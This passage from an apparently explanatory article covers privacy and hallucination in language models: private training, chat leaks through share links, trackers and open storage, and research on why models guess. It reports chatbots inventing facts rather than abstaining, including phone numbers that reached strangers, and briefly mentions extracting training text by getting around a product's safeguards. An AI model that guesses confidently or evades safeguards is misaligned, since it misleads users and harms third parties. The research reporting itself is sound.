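| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This conclusion is a little generous on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scored almost nine points higher than VaultGemma. But Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe than VaultGemma, so private training may not explain the whole gap between them.

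The loss is largest on TriviaQA, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare information. Ramesh and colleagues found that when privately trained models had not learned a fact, they tended to make up something false rather than abstain. They had several models write encyclopedia articles from a title alone, then used another model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with Gemma 2 2B is useful because it was trained on the same mixture of data as VaultGemma, though it has about twice as many weights. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the articles were all newer than its training data.

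The noise appears to shift probability from the right token to many wrong ones. Ordinary models already tend to make up answers about facts that appeared only once in training, and private training seems to extend the problem to more common facts. The automatic checker often disagreed with human raters about individual claims, but in a separate experiment with a privately fine-tuned model, the raters also found more unsupported claims. Private training therefore prevents privacy leakage but makes misinformation somewhat worse. None of these models had the post-training that teaches a chatbot to admit ignorance, which might reduce the effect.

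### Why larger models do without it

VaultGemma does not appear to have a larger successor. Google DeepMind's product page, *VaultGemma*, still offers the 1-billion-weight model with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Google Research's list of posts through October 5, 2026, *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention*, includes no newer model. There is no public sign that the developers of the leading chatbots pre-train their models this way.

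The amount of computing required is probably the main reason. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, trained models with up to 778 million weights and used the results to predict how best to use a given amount of computing. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. Extra computing also stops helping at some point unless the developer gets more data or accepts a larger $\varepsilon$. VaultGemma's batches add up to about 53 trillion tokens, or about 53,000 per weight. The rule of thumb for ordinary models is 20 tokens per weight, though developers often exceed it for small models.

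Larger models are also harder to train privately. Clipping keeps the useful part of each update at a fixed size, but the software adds noise to every weight, so the total noise grows with the model. Wang and colleagues propose a way to transfer settings from small private models to larger ones, but as of October 2026 their language experiments had only reached the scale of GPT-2.

Developers might be able to protect people with much less noise. The standard guarantee assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update during training, whereas a chatbot's users see only its answers. Ertan and van Dijk prove that DP-SGD cannot combine strong privacy with high accuracy against such an attacker, and they attribute this limit more to the assumption than to the algorithm. McKenna and colleagues mention earlier work in which training with even an $\varepsilon$ above 1,000 stopped attackers from reconstructing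 training data. At that level, though, the formula guarantees almost nothing, so the developer again has to rely on tests.

Differential privacy is already in commercial use for much smaller models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how Google trains the models that suggest words on its Android keyboard. The largest one trained on the company's new system has 10 million weights. Because the training data is grouped by device, Google can protect everything a device contributes. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as fast with a new model as with its predecessor, though the new model's privacy budget was a third the size.

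For large models, a cheaper option is to apply the method only during fine-tuning, when a company adapts an existing model to its own data. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) presents tools for this. Private fine-tuning can protect a hospital's notes or a bank's emails, but the VaultGemma Team warns that calling such a model "private" can create false confidence, because it still contains anything it memorized in pre-training.

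Neither approach protects what people type into the finished model. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 with differential privacy and then gave it 1,500 new prompts. They identified the right prompt every time from the numbers the model computed internally, even with $\varepsilon$ at 2. Differential privacy in training also doesn't protect the chat logs a company stores.

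## User conversations exposed by chatbot products

Chatbot companies usually store conversations so that users can return to them. Outsiders sometimes obtain them even though the model has memorized none of the text. In 2025 and 2026, public share links, tracking software on chatbot websites and poorly secured storage exposed users' conversations.

### Share links in search results

When a user presses a chatbot's share button, the company puts a copy of the conversation on a web page that anyone with the address can open. The user may only want to send it to a friend, but the conversation can appear in search results if a search engine finds a link to the page and the company has not blocked search engines from collecting it. Strangers can then find it by searching for a name or phrase it contains.

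Conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT and Grok turned up in search results in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT users had to tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable, and some apparently did not realize what that meant. OpenAI removed the option at the end of July, after people found private conversations on Google. Grok's share button offered no such choice, which may be why more than 370,000 of its conversations became searchable.

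LeakyLM, a report on four chatbots published in May 2026 by IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, found that Grok conversations were open by default to anyone who had the address. Chats by people without an account were always public. Grok's website was also sending the addresses to advertising companies, which could use them to open the conversations.

### Trackers on chatbot websites

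Many website owners add trackers to their pages. These are small programs from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visits and advertising. A tracker runs in the visitor's browser and typically sends its maker the page's address and title, along with an ID number stored in a cookie. On a shop's website, the title might be the name of a pair of shoes.

A chatbot's website often gives each conversation its own page, with an automatic title that summarizes the user's question. If someone asks how to cope with panic attacks, for example, the site might title the chat "Coping with panic attacks". When the user next opens the chat, a tracker on the page can record the visit and send that title to the tracker's maker. If the tracker also collected the user's email address from the sign-up form, its maker can connect the topic to a real person.

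In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in May 2026 on 42 platforms, of which 25 were general chatbots and 17 specialized in health, law or education. They used Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser, to record everything the browser sent out during a session. On the general chatbots, they created an account, asked about the weather, asked for a dentist in a second chat and switched between the two. They then searched the recorded traffic for their prompts and the chat titles.

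Traffic recordings show where the text went, but not which action sent it or how the tracker got it. The researchers therefore tested nine of the leaking platforms again with VisibleV8, a modified browser that logs each operation a page's scripts perform. They submitted a prompt, reopened an old chat, deleted a chat, scrolled and clicked a button, mostly in separate sessions. Six platforms leaked text as soon as the user submitted a prompt, and all nine leaked the title when the user reopened an old chat, so testing only prompt submission would have missed the leaks on three platforms.

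Across the study, 21 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact prompts, counting iAsk's main service and its companion mode separately. In 15 cases, a single company received both the conversation text and the user's email address. One leaked prompt, which the researchers had written for the health chatbots, was about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping.

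Trackers received users' exact prompts in more than one way. You.com put the prompt in the page's URL, so any tracker that recorded the URL also received the prompt. On ZenoChat and Writesonic, Microsoft Clarity copied the prompt from the text box before the chat had a title. Clarity records visits so that a site's owner can replay them.

Several of the platforms had promised in their privacy notices not to sell or share user data for targeted advertising. Bekos and colleagues suggest that the companies may not have understood what the trackers collected. This seems likely in many cases, because the trackers worked just as they do on a shop's website. ChatGPT and Grok removed those trackers before the paper came out, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

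The results are a snapshot of free web accounts, accessed from the eastern United States with all cookies accepted. Other studies found the same problem but not always on the same sites. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that 17 shared information with at least one third party. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent Clarity the full text of the conversation. Bekos and colleagues, however, found that Genspark and ChatOn sent only titles and that SeaArt sent no conversation text. The companies may have changed their settings, or the two teams' methods may have detected different things.

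*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, extended IMDEA's work to nine major services, including Android apps for eight of them. The study found 44 outside organizations, with at least one advertising or tracking service in every product. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps disclosed material from conversations, such as addresses, titles, prompts or screenshots.

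A leaked conversation address exposes the content only if a stranger can open it. ChatGPT and Claude show a conversation only to its owner unless the owner shares it. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner therefore argues that IMDEA's May report was too dramatic, since a leaked address could expose the content only on Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity, an AI search service. This criticism is fair, but ChatGPT was also sending logged-in free users' chat titles to Google Analytics, and a title can be sensitive by itself.

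Besides titles, Grok's shared pages exposed message text in a hidden description meant for link previews. TikTok's tracker collected this text if the user had accepted optional cookies. Rejecting those cookies stopped the TikTok and Meta trackers on Grok but not Google Analytics. The IMDEA researchers had no evidence that any tracking company read the conversations.

### Open storage and hidden intermediaries

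Conversations can also leak from a company's storage. A service typically saves each exchange as a file or database entry, often on rented cloud servers. If someone sets access to the files to public, anyone with the address can download them.

302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other AI services. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found 17.6 million of 302.ai's files in Microsoft cloud storage that anyone could open. More than 144,000 of the files were chat logs, some of which contained dates of birth and home addresses. Several logs came from the customer-service chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had probably never heard of 302.ai. 302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it, and the researchers found no evidence that criminals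 had downloaded the data.

Prompts may pass through several such companies. OpenRouter, for example, forwards requests to many inference providers, the companies that run the models. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that his team at the security company Dragos put canary tokens, or unique fake secrets, into two million prompts to find out who was reading them along the way. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that the tokens included login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so when someone tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt that person had seen.

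Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that intruders had broken into at least three providers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, although the earliest break-in dated back to mid-July. Resellers also read prompts and passed them to other companies, even when the sender had asked for zero data retention, which means the provider should not routinely store a prompt after answering it.

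Dragos identified the Chinese AI company MiniMax as one source of exposed data, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. OpenRouter withdrew its zero-retention label from 125 of the model services it lists and removed three providers, which it had not named by December 1. It reported no breach of its own systems.

The two million figure counts the prompts Dragos sent, not the prompts that leaked. The test detects a leak only when someone reading a prompt tries to use the bait, so it may have missed other leaks.

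### How conversations become training data

AI companies also use stored conversations to train new models. A company generally selects chats from users whose settings allow it, may filter out some personal details, and turns the rest into training examples. The model can learn to imitate good answers, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings show which answers people prefer. Training on this text adjusts the weights just as training on a web page does, so the model can memorize any private details that remain. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't really know what data the companies remove.

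*Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots were training on consumer conversations by default in September 2026. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) confirms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using conversations for training that month and letting users change their settings. The more detailed rules below come from Mireshghallah and Li's September 2025 overview, and some may have changed since.

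| Chatbot | Default for consumer chats | Where to opt out | What opting out leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Training on, for free and Plus accounts | Settings, OpenAI's privacy site or Temporary Chat | Conversations the user rates |
| Claude | Training on since September 2025, for free and paid accounts | Account settings | Conversations the user rates |
| Gemini | Activity storage on for adults, with training on free users' chats | Gemini controls on Google's activity page | Conversations that human reviewers have seen, kept for up to three years |
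| Grok | Training on for users of X | Data-sharing settings on X | Data already used in training |

Business customers usually get stronger protection. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms exempt them from its September 2025 change. For consumers who did not opt out, that change also extended chat storage from 30 days to five years, which leaves much more time for a breach or misconfiguration to expose a chat.

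A user who has turned off training in ChatGPT may still accidentally hand over a whole conversation for training by clicking thumbs-down on a bad answer. Opting out with one company also has no effect on others. If a shared chat is on a public web page, another developer can collect it and train on it.

An opt-out also doesn't protect people whom users write about. When someone pastes a friend's medical letter into a chatbot, the user's choice about training applies to the friend's information too. Including the same email signature in hundreds of chats makes a model trained on them more likely to memorize it. None of the leaks described above involved a model repeating one user's conversation to another, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

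### Whether researchers focus too much on memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that the most pressing privacy harms have little to do with models repeating their training data word for word. They point to companies that obtain consent through confusing settings, AI agents that pass a user's data to strangers, and models that infer someone's location from a photo. They surveyed 1,322 privacy papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% concerned either memorization or cryptographic protection for conversations, while less than 8% addressed any other privacy problem.

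Anyone who found the address of 302.ai's logs could open them and read whole conversations. Extracting training text from ChatGPT was harder, since it took paid queries and a way around the product's safeguards.

But these leaks don't fit neatly into the neglected 8%, because only about half of the other 92% concerned memorization, and the rest concerned protecting conversations. Cryptography, however, solves only part of the problem. If providers could run models on encrypted prompts, an intruder or a stranger who found an open archive would get unreadable text. But a tracker reads the conversation in the user's browser, where it has to be legible, and a share button is meant to let other people read it.

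Simpler measures would help more in those cases. Bekos and colleagues recommend vaguer chat titles and analytics tools that measure usage without collecting what people write. Companies can also tell search engines not to list shared chats. Such fixes may attract few researchers because they are not very interesting technically, but interest in the problem seems to be growing. The tracker studies by Bekos and colleagues, Oliveira and colleagues and the *Tracking Conversations* team all came after the survey ended in 2025.

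Mireshghallah and Li's argument is less convincing if read to mean that memorization matters little. A company can quickly remove a tracker or close an open archive, even if it can't recall copies that others have made. It has no similarly simple way to remove a conversation from a model's weights. Mireshghallah and Li's own list of incidents includes models that repeat users' chats from their training data, and because chats are used for training by default, many more of them can end up in that data.

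## The birthday test and why models guess

A model can give a false personal detail without having memorized anything about the person. In the birthday test, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Newer models do this too. In November 2025, the same researchers asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek's chatbot what "PGGB" stands for, and each made up a different expansion. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of their paper that *Nature* published in April 2026, reports this result. Both versions attribute the problem to pre-training, which produces models that make up facts of this kind, and to the tests developers use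 afterwards, which reward models that keep guessing.

### Writing a true statement and recognizing one

False training data is an obvious source of false answers, so Kalai and colleagues assume the training data contains nothing false. They ask whether a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, would still produce errors. To answer this, they compare writing a statement with the easier task of deciding whether a finished statement is valid.

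Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training data, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and as rejecting it otherwise. The paper proves that

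$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2 \cdot \mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error, $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the last two terms are small, a model writes errors at least twice as often as it misjudges statements.

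The factor of two comes from the two ways to fail the test. A false statement makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but a model that accepts it writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. If the model instead rejects some true statements that are common in real text, it gives them a combined probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. A calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total probability as they have in real text, so whatever the true ones don't receive must go to false ones.

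For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is tiny. Each person has 364 wrong dates, against one right date and the option of abstaining.

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The proof requires only a weak version of calibration, in which the model assigns probabilities above the $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ threshold to its own output about as often as to real text. Pre-training pushes the difference between these two rates, $\delta$, toward zero, because if they differed, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would bring the model closer to its training text. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, though post-training can undo this.

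A model that never makes errors must therefore be badly calibrated in this sense, which is not a bad thing. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it answers only with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, and argue that this is true only of base models.

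Models misjudge statements for several reasons, which produce different kinds of false output. Sometimes the model is badly suited to the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and got 1. Training data also contains misconceptions, which base models repeat and post-training partly corrects. Models get birthdays wrong because there is no pattern to learn.

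### Facts that appear only once

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. The publication date of Stephen King's novel *The Shining*, 1977, is arbitrary because it doesn't follow from any rule, so a model can learn it only by seeing it. Systematic facts follow from rules, and the result below doesn't cover them.

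Kalai and colleagues find that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%, so we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

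The facts a model has seen matter to its error rate because they are a good guide to how much it hasn't seen. If we remove one of the 10,000 mentions at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining 9,999 contain nothing about that person's birthday. A user's next question is nearly equivalent to the removed mention, so there is roughly a 20% chance that it concerns someone whose birthday isn't in the data, in which case the model can only guess. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* calls this chance the "missing mass". The estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

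The result does not predict that the model will get those 2,000 birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, describes a well-calibrated algorithm that memorizes every fact in its training data yet still hallucinates at close to the singleton rate. Its errors all concern facts missing from that data.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

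$$\mathrm{err} \ge s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the singleton rate, $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and $N$ is the number of training examples. With only 10,000 examples, the term with the square root is about 0.90. Subtracting that from 0.20 gives a negative number, so strictly speaking the bound guarantees nothing in the example above. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, that term shrinks to about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The small example is best read as a scaled-down picture of a very large dataset.

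The bound also makes these assumptions:

- Each correct answer is random and tells the model nothing about the others.
- The training data contains no false answers, and there is only one way to write each fact.
- Users ask about the same people, in the same proportions, as the training text.
- The model is a calibrated base model.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training data is imperfect or users ask about different people. The theorem already allows for some abstentions in the training text, so including them doesn't eliminate the errors. Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice, because post-training can teach a model to abstain far more often than abstentions appear in its training text.

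In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in real models and found the expected pattern between singleton rates, calibration and hallucination. But the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model, its size and the data. The bound is therefore useful for predicting which questions are risky, but much less useful for calculating a chatbot's error rate.

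*Innovation* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that the 2023 framework judges truth only by whether the source of the training text could have produced a statement. If the source is Wikipedia, anything absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct birthday. This criticism of the 2023 framework is fair, but it mostly doesn't apply to the 2025 paper. The 2025 proof works for any set of errors, so we can put only false statements in that set, provided that the training data contains none of them.

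### Why tests reward a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to say it doesn't know Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to do much of this training, because most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing is always the better strategy on these tests, since even a random guess at a birthday has a one-in-365 chance of earning the point and an abstention has none.

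They ran two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its higher accuracy didn't come from greater knowledge, since GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2% when the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time.

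Kalai and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, where another model grades answers to real users' questions from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 as an unhelpful reply, while an otherwise fair answer with some hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$ and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns one point and an abstention earns zero. A model that has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

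$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty as two, which is a slip.) If the model is 50% sure, it can expect $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ point from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should abstain. If it is 90% sure, it can expect 0.6 points and should answer.

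School exams have long penalized wrong answers. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in the question itself, which the *Nature* version calls an "open rubric", and in doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate hallucination tests that few people look at. Without a stated penalty, a model that guesses readily and one that doesn't just reflect different assumptions about what the user wants.

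In February 2026 the researchers tried this on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. On ordinary SimpleQA, the scores imply that the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%. But accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would probably leave the safeguard out. When the questions stated the scoring rule, models with the safeguard scored higher at every penalty. The result with no penalty is less impressive, because there the researchers had replaced abstaining with picking the better of the two answers.

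However, when the questions in this experiment came with a stated penalty of three or nine points for a mistake, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Telling a model the penalty doesn't help enough if the model overestimates its chance of being right, so better scoring has to be combined with better training.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a working safeguard look bad, and developers who compete on those scores probably respond to them. It doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks, and only the companies could measure how strongly they respond to the scores.

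Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. People rarely tell chatbots how sure they want an answer to be, so a test without stated penalties is closer to ordinary use. Mistakes also vary in seriousness. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than inventing the weight limit of an elevator, so no single penalty suits both.

In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, even as models improve or search the web, because some questions have no available answer, such as the date of an unlisted birthday. Search reduces hallucinations, but when it finds nothing useful, an accuracy score still rewards a guess. Search can also introduce errors when a system wrongly combines information from the pages it finds.

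### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. The company's launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

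Artificial Analysis updated the benchmark in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, adding new ones and correcting ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test now has 3,000 private questions, which models answer without tools. It therefore measures what a model can recall from its weights, and a chatbot with web search may do better.

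The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is not the share of answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so it leaves out every question the model got right. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 24 wrong, and abstains on 16. Its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%, although only 24% of all its responses were wrong. A model with 90 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 4 abstentions has the same 60% rate, but a user would see a quarter as many false statements. The rate tells us what a model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer.

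These are the results for leading models from October and November 2026. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the other three come from its October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Martindale reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) that Carbon was the model least likely to hallucinate. At high effort, however, Argon had a lower rate than Carbon. Carbon's rate at medium effort is also 4%.

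The differences are too large to come from knowledge alone. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy on the benchmark, yet it guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers are therefore wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. The best models know far more than those of a year earlier, but several of them still guess when they don't know the answer, as o4-mini did.

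A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, because a model that abstained on everything would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

Artificial Analysis has partly made the change that Kalai and colleagues wanted. Its main ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this benchmark and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. Although accuracy has twice the weight, many models lose more from a wrong guess than they gain from a right one. For example, the model with 60 right answers, 24 wrong and 16 abstentions gets 6 index points for accuracy and 2 for avoiding hallucinations. If it guesses on one more question, it gains about 0.02 points when it is right and loses about 0.13 when it is wrong, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is at least 84% sure.

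However, cutting GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate from 59% to zero would add only about three points out of 100 to its overall score, and it ranks second without them. The benchmark also covers professional knowledge, not private individuals, so it doesn't measure how often these models would make up somebody's phone number.

### Memorizing and inventing

The extraction experiments and the singleton rate suggest that models tend to memorize facts that occur often in their training data and to make up answers about facts that occur rarely or never. Repetition helps a model get Einstein's birthday right, but it also makes a much-copied phone number easier to extract. People with little about them online are safer from extraction, but if a model answers a question about them, it is more likely to make something up.

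But a good learner may need to store rare facts as well. Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) counts an example as memorized if a model labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have done so otherwise. Feldman argues that much real data has a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Each rare kind hardly matters by itself, but together they make up a substantial part of what the model will encounter later, so a model that ignores them all will do badly on that part.

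The model also can't store only the useful unusual examples. As *SoK* (2023) notes, a mislabeled example looks statistically the same during training as the only example of a rare group. A spam filter trained on a single strange message marked as safe can't tell whether the label is a mistake or more such messages will follow. To do as well as possible, it has to remember both mislabeled and rare examples.

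Feldman's proof covers labels, such as "spam" or "safe", not the sentences a chatbot writes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites that study as evidence for the theory but says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorization may also help models handle new cases by letting them combine rare examples they have memorized.

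For personal data, the argument implies a trade-off between protecting privacy and answering correctly. If a birthday appears in a single obituary, a model has to memorize it to answer a relative's question correctly, and it can then give the same answer to a stranger. If developers prevent the model from storing the birthday, they protect the family's privacy, but the model can only guess or abstain when the relative asks. VaultGemma showed the same trade-off.

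Models can reproduce rare facts and get common ones wrong. Researchers have extracted some personal details that appeared in only one training document. Models have also often invented references to books and articles, even though publications should have a low singleton rate because they tend to appear in many places, such as authors' web pages, CVs and other works' bibliographies.

Kalai and colleagues discuss this exception. It doesn't contradict their bound, which sets only a minimum, and they suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model may mix up a reference's author, title and year even if the reference appeared many times in its training data. The same could happen to a person's name, employer and phone number, even if each is common in the data, producing a false statement made entirely of real personal details.

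## Chatbots that gave out real phone numbers and addresses

In June 2025, news outlets reported that Barry Smethurst had asked Meta's AI assistant in WhatsApp how to contact a British train company, TransPennine Express. The assistant gave him the phone number of a stranger named Gray. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, treats the mistake as a leak of personal data.

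Meta disagreed, at least in part. *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company*, a news report on the case, quotes a spokesperson who pointed out that Gray's number was on his business website and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. The spokesperson also said that Meta doesn't train the assistant on the numbers people use to register for WhatsApp. That makes a leak from WhatsApp registration data unlikely, but the model could still have memorized or retrieved the number from the website, or made it up.

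### When an invented number reaches someone

Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 phone numbers in a range are in use, and a model invents a number in that range at random. The number has a 70% chance of reaching a real subscriber. Any particular subscriber has only a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the unwanted call, so it looks like an extraordinary coincidence to the person who gets it, even though the number was likely to be somebody's.

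The harm also depends on how often the model invents the same number. If 10,000 users each dial one invented number, and the numbers are spread evenly over a large range in which 70% are in use, about 7,000 calls reach someone, and few people get more than one or two. If the model always invents the same number, there is a 70% chance that one person gets all 10,000 calls and a 30% chance that nobody gets any.

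In Gray's case, the matching digits suggest that the chatbot made the number up. Few unrelated numbers share their first five digits by chance, so the model may have memorized only the beginning of the helpline's number. Most UK phone numbers have 11 digits, which would have left six to fill in. Those six digits allow a million combinations, many of which would be someone's real number.

The number's appearance on a website, however, favors memorization or retrieval over invention. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the numbers in use also appear online. A web search would then find an invented number that happened to belong to a subscriber 10% of the time, but would nearly always find a memorized or retrieved one. Meta's discovery would therefore raise the odds of memorization or retrieval, relative to invention, about tenfold.

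The model may have combined the two numbers, which would fit both clues. It writes one token at a time, so it could have begun the helpline's number correctly and then continued with Gray's, which starts the same way. Meta could investigate this in its logs and training data, but nobody outside the company can determine whether it happened.

Meta AI also gave out the number of Rob Price, a Business Insider correspondent, as its own. According to Futurism, strangers in a WhatsApp group asked him questions in Spanish because the chatbot had told a user they could add it to group chats with his number. Reporters often publish a number for tips, so the model may have memorized or retrieved Price's, but this is a guess.

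### One number for many businesses

In 2026 several people reported repeated calls from strangers. Novak recounts that a software developer in Israel, featured in Eileen Guo's May 13 article in MIT Technology Review, started getting customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. *‘AI gave me your number’* (Cuthbertson, 2026) describes a Reddit user who had been getting calls for over a month from people looking for a lawyer, a product designer or a locksmith. The callers all said they had found the number through Google's AI.

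A spokesperson for ClearNym, a company that removes people's data from the web, told Cuthbertson that the cause was years of data brokerage. Data brokers collect and sell information about people, and developers may well have trained models on some of it. But a broker's record links a number to a person, so it wouldn't explain why a chatbot presented the same number as a lawyer's and a locksmith's. ClearNym also has a commercial interest in blaming brokers.

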